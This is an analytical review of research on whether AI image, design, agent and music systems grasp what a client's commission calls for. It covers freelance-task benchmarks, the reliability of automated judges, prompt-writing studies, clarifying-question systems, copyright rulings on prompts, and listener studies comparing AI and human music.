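In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. By July 2026 the best was Anthropic's Fable 5, which succeeded on 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center, a research nonprofit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3. Stronger models have appeared since, so the current best rate is probably higher.

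Better models account for only part of the rise. The earliest runs had a one-hour time limit and little useful software installed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The July runs allowed up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, for Fable 5, $150 a project. A second agent also played a demanding client and sent work back for changes.

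In the 2025 results, 45.6 per cent of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had corrupted files and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent returned eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. An agent can make all of these mistakes even when it understands what the client wants.

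These failures also make it harder to judge what the agents understood. When a video stops after eight seconds, evaluators can't tell whether its tone would have suited the client. They should be able to judge more as the files improve, and the July examples are already closer to that point. One job was to redesign an engagement ring around a marquise-cut stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but up close its prongs were crude and rounded, and the Center says a client wouldn't accept it as finished work.

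Neither publication gives separate success rates for design, video and audio. In 2025 the few successes were mostly creative work, including logos, advertisements, sound effects for a retro video game and vocals separated from their accompaniment. This fits the *ServImage* results, where generators did well on some kinds of self-contained pictures.

The evaluators' 94.4 per cent agreement is weak evidence that they were more consistent than the annotators, who agreed 67.9 per cent of the time. Nearly all the work failed in 2025, and two people who each rejected 97 per cent of it at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex.

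The index leaves out projects that require contact with the client, so an agent isn't penalized for failing to ask questions. The professional who did each job supplied the brief and files, and the researchers checked that these were enough to complete it. Brand and Burnham point out that real work often involves long exchanges to find out what the client wants, though they think self-contained tasks are more realistic for freelancers than for office staff.

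### Automated judges and their errors

Paying people to inspect whole projects is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. This agent opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI version. The Center adjusted one threshold until the judge's overall acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 per cent. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

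| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center argues that the judge has trouble because checking such work takes the same software skills that agents lack when doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed, untextured lump, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

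Ji and colleagues had a similar problem with simpler work. They trained a model to predict their annotators' verdicts, and it was correct on 82 per cent of images in a held-out test. Always predicting rejection would be correct about 66 per cent of the time across the full set. But the model's totals for particular systems were far off. People accepted 10 per cent of the generator FLUX-1.1-Pro's jobs, while the model predicted 58 per cent. For Seedream 4.0, people accepted 31 per cent and the model predicted none. The predictions moved FLUX-1.1-Pro from fourteenth place in earnings to third, so even the ranking of systems can be wrong. Ji and colleagues treat the predictions as a rough proxy and base their conclusions on the human verdicts.

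Both cases are reasons for caution about *DesignTaste*, which relies on a single automated judge and has no human scores to check it against. An uncalibrated judge can get absolute comparisons wrong, such as a lead of 0.4 or 1.4 points over human work. The overestimates of 2.3 to 2.9 times can't be applied directly to these scores, because they concern pass rates for whole projects. 3D files also couldn't have caused errors here, because the judge was given only flat images.

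This judge and the award juries seem to have applied different standards. The judge gave an award-winning advertisement for Squarespace, which sells domain names, 65 out of 100 and ArtArk's version 87. On posters, it rated all six generators 6 to 13 points above the winners for visual organization. The generators may arrange posters better than prize-winning designers, but it seems at least as likely that the judge gave tidy layouts higher scores while the jury preferred something stranger.

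The originality result is easier to believe than the theme result. If the judge overrates AI work, as the Center's judge did, the true gap in originality is wider than the scores show, and AI's small leads on theme may not exist.

### Reading a purpose from a finished design

In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Deganutti and colleagues asked three language models to infer the purpose of finished designs, using 989 commercial templates. Software compared each answer with a sentence a person had written. The models scored 88.5 to 89.6 out of 100 on one measure of similarity in meaning and 91.4 to 92.7 on the other.

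Those scores are close to the ceiling, but the researchers consider the task only partly solved because they think the measures are too coarse. Both measures reward an answer for being on the right topic, so a model that recognises a food promotion scores well even if it mistakes a limited-time offer for general brand advertising. Several purposes can also explain the same picture, so good and mediocre answers tend to get similar scores. "To brighten a hospital corridor for patients" would probably score well as the purpose of either ward's mural. The ranking is another reason for doubt, since Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came first on both measures.

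The researchers suggest that richer descriptions, with separate entries for audience, platform and emotional response, might tell the models apart. A follow-up, *GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), partly followed this suggestion, using GPT-5.5 to check whether an answer had the same type of design, message, audience and tone as the human description. Qwen3.5, a small open model, scored 55.8 out of 100 before training on examples and 72.9 after. The marking scheme also heavily penalises long answers, so part of that gain may come from learning to be brief.

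The team then used the trained model to test how recognisable a design's purpose remains after AI remakes it. A language model turned the layout data for 100 designs, including their wording and colours, into prompts, which image generators used to redraw the designs. The trained model scored 72.9 on the originals, 65.0 on the versions by FLUX.2-dev and 52.5 on those by the older FLUX.1-dev. The purpose was therefore harder to recognise in the AI versions, though less so with the better generator.

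Training the prompt writer further made the FLUX.2 versions follow the specifications more closely, raising their score for this from 0.560 to 0.647 out of 1. Their score for purpose fell from 65.0 to 61.6, while the purpose score with FLUX.1 barely changed. A three-point drop on 100 designs may be noise, but these results don't show that following the specifications more closely made the purpose clearer.

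Making a design for a stated purpose is also harder than recognising a design's purpose. When Deganutti and colleagues gave two generators an intent, a description of the layout and the exact words to include, only about three-quarters of the text came out correctly. This is mostly a lettering failure, and newer systems may have fixed much of it. Professional designers could judge whether the layouts would have worked, but Deganutti and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has almost no human evaluation.

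### Why the results seem to disagree

The four tests set different tasks and measured success differently.

| Test | What the system had to produce | Standard | Who or what judged | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: paid jobs | One or more images | A client would pay | Trained annotators | 70.5% of jobs |
| Chen and colleagues: award winners | One image | The winner's score | One language model | 1.4 points ahead on posters, 0.4 on ADC works |
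| Mazeika and colleagues: freelance projects | A complete set of files | At least as good as the professional's work | Three human evaluators | 15.8% of projects |
| Deganutti and colleagues: design templates | A description of purpose | A person's description | Text-similarity software | 92.7 out of 100 |

The number of parts in a project explains much of the gap between AI's results on single images and on whole projects. Nano Banana Pro had 80 per cent of its individual images accepted. If a project had eight parts, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being good enough, all eight would pass only 17 per cent of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the drop is usually less steep, but a system that makes good pictures can still fail most projects that have many parts.

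Whether evaluators see the professional's work also matters. An annotator who sees a decent logo by itself may well think a client would pay for it, but seeing the professional's logo beside it gives an evaluator a reason to say no. The freelance projects are the only ones of the four where people made that comparison.

None of the four studies uses a paired-context test or has the real client judge the result, so they can't show whether the systems understand a client's situation. For example, a *ServImage* annotator who had only the hospital's email would probably have accepted the jungle of grinning animals.

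Evaluators of the freelance projects would have had a slightly better chance of catching that mistake, because they would have seen the muralist's quiet landscape next to the jungle and might have wondered why the two were so different. The muralist's inferences about the ward would then have counted, even if the brief never mentioned them. But the published failure categories cover bad files, missing parts, poor quality and inconsistency, and don't count work that was well made but wrong for the client.

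## When a person works with a generator, who supplies the understanding?

In most of those tests, an AI system received the brief directly. In everyday work, a person often stands between the client and the generator. A designer who has visited the palliative ward can type "a pale meadow in mid-morning light, with an empty path", and the generator needs no information about dying patients. The mural may suit the corridor very well, but the designer worked out what the ward needed.

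A person can work out what the situation calls for, write the prompt, choose among the results and correct the chosen one. Researchers have measured prompt writing much more thoroughly than the other steps.

### What designers do with a brief

For *Brief2Design*, Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026) interviewed six designers at CyberAgent, the Japanese internet company where both researchers work. The designers had 10 to 28 years' experience and made banner advertisements, game interfaces, posters, catalogues and logos. Some requests came with detailed specifications or a rough draft, while others gave little more than the general situation and the target audience.

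The designers first filled in missing details by asking the client, comparing the job with past projects and drawing on their own experience. One said that experienced salespeople often bring back the details a designer needs. The designers then settled on a direction, often in words. A logo designer wrote down keywords, expanded them like a mind map and put off drawing until the core words were clear. Next, the designers tried layouts, typefaces and pictures separately and combined the best parts of different versions.

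Kikuchi and Ogawa built a system around this routine:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, sorts the brief into eight fields, such as business context, target audience, tone and restrictions. It leaves a field empty if the brief has nothing for it, and suggests entries if the designer asks.
2. It proposes objects, backgrounds, wording, typography and layouts, most of them with a preview picture, and the designer selects or edits them.
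3. It merges the selected elements into one prompt, from which an image generator makes the design.

Given the hospital's email, the system would probably leave the target audience blank, which would usefully remind the designer to call the hospital. But the designer can also click for suggestions, and GPT-4o might offer "young patients and their families", a sensible guess but wrong for this ward. The system does the sorting and much of the proposing, but it doesn't contact the client or consult past projects, so the designer still has to find out which suggestions are true.

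Twelve other designers at the company compared Brief2Design with a chat interface that used the same models. For each job, they had 15 minutes to make two different proposals. They submitted both in 17 of 24 jobs with Brief2Design and in 22 of 24 with the chat, though some complained of slow generation or a confusing submission page. They rated the usefulness of Brief2Design's sorting of requirements 4.2 out of 5, its suggestions for missing requirements 3.8, and its merging of elements 3.2. Nobody scored the designs for fit to the brief, so the trial can't show whether a tidier list of requirements led to better work.

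### Do artists write better prompts than other people?

If writing a prompt takes an artist's understanding, artists should get better results than other people from the same generator. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople. The artists had 22 years' experience on average, and the laypeople were matched to them by education and whether English was their first language. Everyone used the same fast version of Stable Diffusion, with at most 30 words and two minutes per prompt.

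In four trials, participants tried to copy a reference picture. In four more, they tried to get a picture as different from the reference as possible, but their prompt had to start with a fixed description of the reference, such as "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper". Software then scored how similar each result was to its reference, with 1 meaning identical.

The artists' copies were closer to the reference than the laypeople's by 0.03, and their deliberately different pictures were further from it by 0.02. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Being an artist accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the copying task and 1 per cent in the other. Participants also chose the best of four pictures after each prompt, and artists chose no better than laypeople, perhaps because the four were usually very similar.

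GPT-4o copied about as well as the artists and, on average, did better than both groups at making something different. But the best single results came from people, and GPT-4o's pictures varied less than the artists'.

These tasks leave out most of what makes a commission hard. A participant copying a jungle could see it, but a muralist has to work out what the hospital wants. Looking less like a Mini Cooper also doesn't make a picture a better answer to anyone's brief. The experiment shows that artists are slightly better at describing and inventing pictures, and that a 2024 language model could roughly match them.

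### Language models against experienced prompters

*AtelierEval* (2026) comes closer to commissioned work. Its 360 tasks divide equally into open-ended briefs, tightly constrained briefs and pictures to imitate. The prompters were eight language models, 24 novices and 24 people who had long experience with image generators and had to show examples of their work. Each prompter wrote one prompt per task without seeing any results. Four generators then each made four pictures from every prompt, and an automated judge selected the best from each generator. The table shows the average percentage of checklist items that the selected pictures met.

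| Task | Novices | Skilled people | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended brief | 79.4 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Constrained brief | 51.4 | 75.7 | 41.8 |
| Picture to imitate | 40.0 | 58.9 | 60.9 |

On open-ended briefs, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the skilled participants, and models from Anthropic and Google scored 94.4 and 92.0. The gap between skilled participants and novices may partly reflect effort, since skilled participants received $50 for an expected 1.5 to 3 hours, while novices received $12 for 45 to 60 minutes.

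A typical constrained task asks for a four-panel comic with set captions, a red alarm clock and a character in a blue shirt. Pasting the task unchanged into GPT-Image-1 produced images that met 69.6 per cent of the requirements, but letting GPT-5.2 write the prompt cut this to 47.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to a conflict between the language model's reasoning and the generator's own rewriting of prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's prompts contained only 37.5 per cent of the requirements before any generator received them, compared with 78.1 per cent for prompts written by skilled people. Leading language models don't usually omit most of the requirements they are given, so the test's set-up may be partly responsible.

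The open-ended result matters more here, but the checklists mostly cover what a brief states. One brief is for a photographic mountain sunset for a hotel in the Alps, on the theme "Majesty of Nature", that will look premium and peaceful to wealthy guests. Its checklist covers mountains, sunset, mist in the valleys, a photographic style, and the absence of people, roads and buildings, all of which the brief states. No item tests whether a guest would find the picture peaceful. The judge did rate mood, composition, colour and technical quality separately, and scored GPT-5.2 slightly above the skilled people, at 4.27 to 4.14 out of 5, but those ratings came from a language model and not from a hotel.

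Some prompters misread even this kind of brief. Several focused on the hotel, and one generator produced pictures of hotel interiors. For a magazine cover about air pollution, the model Qwen3-VL wrote that the image "conveys a quiet, powerful message". The judge marked this down because the prompt repeated the client's aim without turning it into anything a generator could draw.

The generator can also make up for a weak prompt. On open-ended briefs, skilled people outscored novices by 27.5 points with the older generator SDXL but by only 6 points with GPT-Image-1, which rewrites prompts. The gap was 17 points with Google's Nano Banana Pro, which also reasons about prompts, so narrowing it evidently takes more than a built-in language model.

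These results weaken the argument that people supply the understanding, at least for the step of turning an open-ended written brief into a prompt. But neither people nor models could ask the client questions in *AtelierEval*, so it can't measure what a designer adds by doing so.

### How a system chooses what to ask

A system that asks good questions could take over some of that work too. Meera Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind built three question-asking systems for *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*. One of them follows an explicit procedure.

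It begins by turning the prompt into a "belief graph", a list of the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model estimates how likely each thing is to appear, how likely each possible value of an attribute is, and how important each is to the picture. The system then scores every uncertain attribute:

score = importance of the thing × importance of the attribute × probability that the thing appears × entropy

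Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one value is certain, and it rises as more values become equally likely. The table applies the formula to the hospital mural, using invented numbers and giving entropy in bits.

| Attribute | Importance (thing × attribute) | Probability | Possible values | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the animals | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.6 | Cartoon 0.5, realistic 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
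| Time of day in the sky | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.9 | Morning 0.8, evening 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Colour of the border | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.5 | Four colours, 0.25 each | 2.00 | 0.06 |

The border is the most uncertain attribute, but hardly anyone would care about it, so the system shows a question about the animals, with likely answers to pick from. Suppose the manager chooses "realistic". One language model call turns the question and answer into a statement, and another adds it to the prompt. The system then rebuilds the graph from the new prompt, sets the probability of "realistic" to 1 and its importance for further questions to 0, and rescores the remaining attributes.

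In the other two systems, a language model chooses the question. One gives the model the graph, and the other gives it only the conversation and some principles for good questions. Hahn and colleagues tested all three systems with simulated users who had a target picture in mind. On 30 artistic scenes, an automated measure of how well the result matched the target's full description gave 0.35 without questions, 0.69 with the formula, 0.86 with the graph and 0.96 with only the conversation and principles. So a system can ask good questions without an explicit record of its uncertainty, but the record is still useful because the client can read and correct it.

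Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They ranked four pictures for each scene, one from each of the three questioning systems and one made without questions. Across three sets of scenes, they ranked the picture made without questions first for content 13 to 22 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The difference was clearer for style, where they ranked it first 3 to 16 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024.

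The graph also leaves out information that matters for commissions, because it lists only what might be in the picture. A system could ask twenty sensible questions about animals, skies and borders without learning who will see the picture in the corridor of the palliative ward.

A more general principle is to ask whichever question would most improve the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines a question's value this way:

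value of a question = expected quality of the best work after the answer − expected quality of the best work without it

In the earlier invented example, asking which ward it is raises the artist's chance of picking the right kind of mural by 0.15, from 0.67 to 0.82. Asking about the border doesn't improve that chance, no matter how uncertain its colour is.

A system can't calculate such values exactly, because it has no direct access to what the client wants, so the researchers trained a small language model to estimate them. They broke detailed picture descriptions into separate facts, hid some and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. They then had the model question a simulated user and rewarded it for the share of hidden facts it recovered. In 456 sessions with 76 real people, the trained model helped them match a reference picture more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer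 questions and in less time.

The researchers point out that the right question depends on the picture's purpose. If a picture of a family at breakfast is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table matters more than the food. But their training data consists of picture descriptions, which seldom mention a purpose, and their participants had a finished picture to match.

*Beyond Starry Night* (2026) goes a little further towards asking about purpose. Its system makes pictures in the style of a chosen artist, and its instructions tell a language model to pick the one to three missing details that would most improve control of the picture and to give a reason for each question. It can ask what the user wants to express or what is going on in their life, if the answer would help with the image, which is closer to what a muralist would ask. *SIDiffAgent* (2026) lets its system either ask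 about an unclear phrase or guess what it means. Guessing saves the client time but makes it more likely that the picture will be wrong.

### Correcting the work and remembering the client

Clients often discover what they want only when they see a draft. Some systems now revise their own drafts before showing them. *RAISE* (2026) has a language model list the prompt's requirements, each covering a single visible fact, and sort them into satisfied and unsatisfied. After each round, the model checks the new picture, updates the list and suggests adjustments. This should catch a missing bench but not the grinning jungle, because the jungle fits the request.

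An AI critic that plays the client, like the one in the July freelance tests, has the same limit unless it has facts the maker lacks. A ward sister who sees the draft and says "not the boat" adds information from outside the system. Her corrections may therefore greatly improve the mural without showing that the generator understood the ward, since she found the mistake and the generator only followed her correction.

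It would be stronger evidence of understanding if the generator applied her correction to the next job without a reminder. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) tested a general assistant that keeps notes on a user's preferences between sessions. Over time, users were satisfied after fewer turns, and participants found the assistant more personal and effective with its memory. Some thought it did worse when sessions covered different kinds of tasks, which suggests that preferences don't transfer easily.

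*Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (2026) reports similar evidence for pictures. People chose among edits meant to change a picture's emotional effect. One participant, for example, kept choosing floating rubbish, and another kept choosing fire. Participants' earlier choices matched their choices on related scenes 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher for negative emotions (70.2 per cent) than for positive ones (63.5 per cent). People's tastes are therefore stable enough to be worth remembering, but a system that relied only on past choices would still often be wrong.

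Memory can also mislead. According to the survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a system with useful memory has to attach each piece of evidence to the right person and update preferences without keeping obsolete ones. In commissions, a preference may also apply only to one setting. Suppose the manager loved last year's cartoon mural for the children's ward. A system that remembers this as "likes cartoons" will do worse on the palliative corridor than one that remembers nothing. A good muralist would understand without thinking that the manager liked cartoons for that ward.

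### Prompts as instructions in copyright law

The US Copyright Office has considered what people contribute by prompting, though only to determine legal authorship. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, it concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current generators enough control over the output to count as its authors.

The argument rests on the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea. The user describes what they want in a prompt, and the system determines how to express it. The Office's example was a long prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the generator filled them in. It also added an out-of-place human hand. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, which the Office took as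 further evidence that the user isn't in control.

In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. A client who only tells a painter what to paint doesn't normally become the author of the painting. The Office's 2025 report accepted the comparison but added that someone who hires a human artist, unlike someone who prompts a generator, can oversee, direct and understand what the artist contributes. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't make the user the author either, because the Office regards this as rolling the dice again. A user can still own rights in their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, or in a creative arrangement or alteration of the generated material. The Office also said its conclusion could change if future systems give users more control.

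In the best-known later ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author, so the appeals court didn't have to decide how much prompting would make a person an author. Jason Allen had raised that question in a 2024 lawsuit in a Colorado federal court over a prize-winning picture that took him at least 624 prompts.

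Authorship in this sense is separate from understanding. The Copyright Office asks who determined the expression, while a hospital needs someone to have worked out what suits the corridor. A ward sister might explain in her prompt exactly why the mural needs a quiet field and no water, and still have no copyright in the result. A painter who misread the job and filled the same corridor with grinning animals by hand would own the copyright in the mural. The Office's reasoning does not credit the generator with understanding the brief either. If the system picks the cat's breed, the user has not made that decision, whether the system picked at random or to suit the client.

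## Can music generators fit a piece to its occasion?

Unlike a mural, music unfolds over time, so a commissioned piece often has to fit the timing of a scene or ceremony that someone else has already set. It also has a function, such as helping people mourn, keeping marchers in step, selling a car or staying unnoticed behind a conversation. If musicians will perform the piece, it has to be something those particular musicians can play.

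### What a composer learns about one scene

Suppose a director needs music for a 70-second scene in which a woman clears out her dead father's kitchen. At 22 seconds she finds a shopping list in his handwriting, and at 41 seconds she laughs at it. Her brother speaks from the doorway at 50 seconds. The director could type "sad piano, about a minute" into a music generator. A composer would normally watch the scene with the director first, and might come away with this:

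| What the director explains | What it changes in the music |
|---|---|
| The audience shouldn't pity her until she laughs | Little or no music before 41 seconds |
| The brother's line matters to the plot | No melody competing with his voice |
| The father played a tune badly on the trumpet in the opening scene | A fragment of that tune could return here |
| The funeral comes next, with the biggest music in the film | This scene has to stay small |
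| The budget covers four string players for one afternoon | Nothing that needs more players or long rehearsal |

The director could put all of this in a prompt, but might not think of the trumpet until the composer asks about the father. Several of these facts also concern the rest of the film, so a system that received only the 70-second clip couldn't work them out.

Getting the timing right is partly arithmetic. At 72 beats a minute, a beat lasts 0.83 seconds, and the 49th beat after the start arrives at 40.8 seconds, slightly before the laugh. The composer can move that beat onto the laugh by slowing the music to 71.7 beats a minute. It is harder to decide whether the music should react to the laugh at all.

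Ceremonies are hard to fit music to because nobody knows exactly how long they will take. An organist can play another verse if the coffin bearers are slow, but a finished recording has a fixed length. Longer pieces also need to develop, because a loop that works for 20 seconds of an advertisement may become tedious during a ten-minute procession.

Directors sometimes want the voice of a particular composer, or of several. Nine composers scored the film *Behemoth!*, and one of them, James Newton Howard, said "Thank God everything doesn't sound like me" (Pond, 2026, *‘Behemoth!’ Composers Explain Why It Took 9 of Them*).

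### Why "sad piano" can be wrong

Researchers usually measure how well music matches a prompt with the CLAP score. CLAP works much like the paired encoders behind MusicLM, turning a text and a recording into two comparable lists of numbers. If *a* is the list for the audio and *t* the list for the text, *Human-CLAP* (2025) gives the score as:

CLAP score = max(*a* · *t* / (|*a*| × |*t*|), 0)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, and the formula replaces negative values with 0. Real lists are long, but if each had only two numbers, a text at (3, 4) and a recording at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The formula doesn't include the scene, so a piece gets the same score whatever the client wants it for.

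Given the prompt "sad piano", a generator would probably produce slow, soft minor chords. According to *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, systems imitate emotion mainly through statistical links between emotion labels and features of sound, such as tempo, loudness and mode (major or minor). These chords fit the prompt and should get a good CLAP score.

But they would be a mistake in the kitchen scene. If they start with the first plate, they prompt the audience to pity the woman 41 seconds too early. If they continue unchanged through the laugh, she may seem to be breaking down when the director wanted relief. A piano melody could also make it harder to hear her brother. The director would reject the piece even though it is sad, uses a piano and lasts about a minute.

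CLAP also has trouble matching the properties in a caption to the right instruments. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) took captions of real recordings and swapped one property between two instruments, such as which of them plays the lead or which enters first. None of the four CLAP-type models they tested reliably scored a recording higher with its original caption than with the altered one. A director who wants the strings to enter after the trumpet therefore can't rely on a CLAP score to check whether they do.

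Checking one property at a time gives more useful feedback. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) breaks a prompt into separate questions and has AI models answer each one. For the kitchen cue, they might be asked whether there is a piano and whether the music sounds sad. The answers would show which instruction a system had missed, but the mournful piano would still pass both questions, much as the jungle mural would pass a requirement checklist.

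Human listeners can notice more if they are asked the right question. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) has an automated judge decide which of two pieces follows the prompt better and, separately, which is more enjoyable, but neither question is about the occasion. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) found that studies collect human ratings in very different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

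Tests on individual short clips don't capture everything people need from a music tool. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) gives the example of requirements described by researchers who designed tools with music therapists, including a songwriting tool for Deaf and hard-of-hearing users.

### Matching music to video

A music generator that receives a video as well as a prompt at least has some information about the scene it is scoring. *Video-Robin* (Lokegaonkar, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and argues that the video alone isn't enough. For example, a travel video could suit either ambient electronic music or acoustic folk, but its creator may want only one of them.

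The same footage can even call for opposite kinds of music. Suppose the kitchen scene belongs to a thriller, and the audience already knows that the woman poisoned her father. The music should now make her laugh chilling. Placing the same scene in two different films would make a good paired-context test for music.

Lokegaonkar and colleagues didn't test this kind of inference. They used two AI models to make their prompts. One described the key, tempo, instruments and chords of each video's original music, and the other combined that description with notes on how the music suited the video. The generator received a description of a soundtrack that someone had already chosen. All the test clips were also cut to ten seconds, and a clip of the kitchen scene that short would end before she finds the list.

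The researchers measured alignment between the video and the music in two ways. The ImageBind score compares embeddings of the two, but ImageBind wasn't trained specifically on music, so the researchers also had Google's Gemini judge seven qualities, including rhythm, emotion and overall alignment. The table also includes the Fréchet audio distance, a measure of audio quality that is lower when a system's output is statistically closer to real music.

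| Music | Gemini: overall | Gemini: emotion | ImageBind | Audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original soundtrack | 2.86 | 3.08 | 0.142 | – |
| Video-Robin | 2.75 | 3.10 | 0.102 | 1.5 |
| M2UGen | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.072 | 4.6 |
| Video2Music | 2.68 | 2.74 | 0.047 | 22.6 |

Gemini gave the original soundtracks and the weakest system nearly the same overall scores, though that system's audio distance was 15 times that of Video-Robin. Perhaps almost any music fits a ten-second clip, or perhaps Gemini is a poor judge of fit. Video-Robin scored slightly higher than the original music on emotion, but either way this isn't good evidence that it understood the videos better. The researchers also had 18 people compare the AI systems' results with each other, but not with the original music. *VIBE* (2026), which describes a later system, uses the same two measures of alignment.

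Timing seems easier to measure. *V2M-Zero* (2026) measures the share of scene cuts that fall within a tenth of a second of a musical beat. This gives fast music an advantage, because a cut at a random moment has a 24 per cent chance of falling that close to a beat at 72 beats a minute and a 50 per cent chance at 150. The kitchen scene has no cuts until it ends, so the measure would also miss the moment the director cares about most.

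### AI and human music for the same videos

Viewers seem to share expectations about what music suits a scene. *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that most viewers picked the composer's intended score as the most appropriate, and that different music could change what a plot seemed to mean.

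Fišer and colleagues' own experiment compared three kinds of soundtrack on 14 video clips of up to 23 seconds, including an ice-cream advertisement, a film trailer and a video about a girl covering bruises with make-up. Ten people first watched the clips in silence. They rated the emotion of each and suggested keywords for its content and for suitable music. The researchers used these answers in three ways:

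- For the human soundtracks, ChatGPT searched 110 excerpts of existing film music for the closest match to the emotion ratings.
- For the detailed AI soundtracks, ChatGPT turned the keywords into prompts with musical instructions, and Stable Audio generated one track from each.
- For the simple AI soundtracks, ChatGPT wrote the prompts from the emotion ratings alone.

Another 88 people then watched all the clips, each with only one kind of soundtrack.

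| Average rating | Human | AI, detailed prompt | AI, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the video (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| How positive the emotion was (1 to 9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| How arousing the clip was (1 to 9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Familiarity of the music (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

The AI music with detailed prompts fitted best, but the comparison was unfair because those prompts included viewers' ideas about suitable music, while the human tracks were matched on emotion alone. The AI soundtracks with simple prompts used the same information as the human ones, and the reported difference in fit between those two was not significant. The viewers' ideas probably explain the best result more than the generator does, since the same generator did worse without them.

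The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test seems to have treated each group's roughly 400 ratings as independent, though each person gave 14. The physical measurements are mostly inconclusive too. Viewers' pupils were wider with both kinds of AI music, but skin measurements suggested that the detailed AI soundtracks were the least arousing of the three.

Because no composer wrote music for these clips, the experiment is closer to the choice many people with small budgets face between searching a music library and generating something new. Stable Audio has also improved since the researchers made the tracks in early 2024.

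### The same brief for a producer and a generator

The study that most resembles a commission comes from the wellness industry. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) gave the same two briefs to Suno and to a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company. One brief asked for a relaxing piece "to eliminate anxiety" and the other for an invigorating piece to improve mood. The AI tracks came from a single round of generation and were not edited.

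In September 2024, 152 people heard one minute of each of the four tracks. They chose which track in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the target emotion. Across both pairs, they preferred the AI track in 51.2 per cent of choices and the producer's in 43.1 per cent. They picked the producer's track as better at conveying the emotion in 58.9 per cent of choices and the AI track in 33.9 per cent. The remaining choices were for neither track or were unclear.

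A client who asked only which track people liked would therefore have picked the AI music, even though listeners thought it was less effective. The difference was largest for the upbeat pair. Among listeners who weren't told who made each track, 51 per cent found the calm AI track more effective than the producer's, but only 11.8 per cent said the same of the upbeat one.

The briefs left little to infer, since they specified details such as soft piano, ambient synthesizers and electronic drums. There was also only one track per maker for each brief, so a single unlucky upbeat track from Suno could explain much of the result. Ray Chaudhuri works for Myndstream, which has a stake in how its own music compares.

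Anxiety scores were used to test whether the music served its purpose. They fell for 74 listeners, rose for 50 and stayed the same for 28. But everyone heard all four tracks between the two measurements, so these figures can't show whether the producer's calm track relieved more anxiety than Suno's.

A larger set of music gave a similar pattern. *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* (Qi, Song and Yu, 2026) tested 16 pieces by human composers and 16 by Suno on 283 students without musical training. Listeners picked the emotion they heard from a list of eight. They identified the intended emotion more often in the human music, by 25.4 percentage points for rage, 21.5 for ecstasy and 17.0 for terror. For grief, the gap was only 4.2 points and wasn't statistically significant.

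These two studies suggest that AI music comes closest to human music when the occasion calls for something quiet or sad, and does worse when it calls for energy. Viewers in Fišer and colleagues' study found the AI soundtracks more arousing than the human ones, but music can be arousing without conveying the right emotion. Music that is recognisably sad can also be wrong for a funeral, as it would be for the man who hated solemn music.

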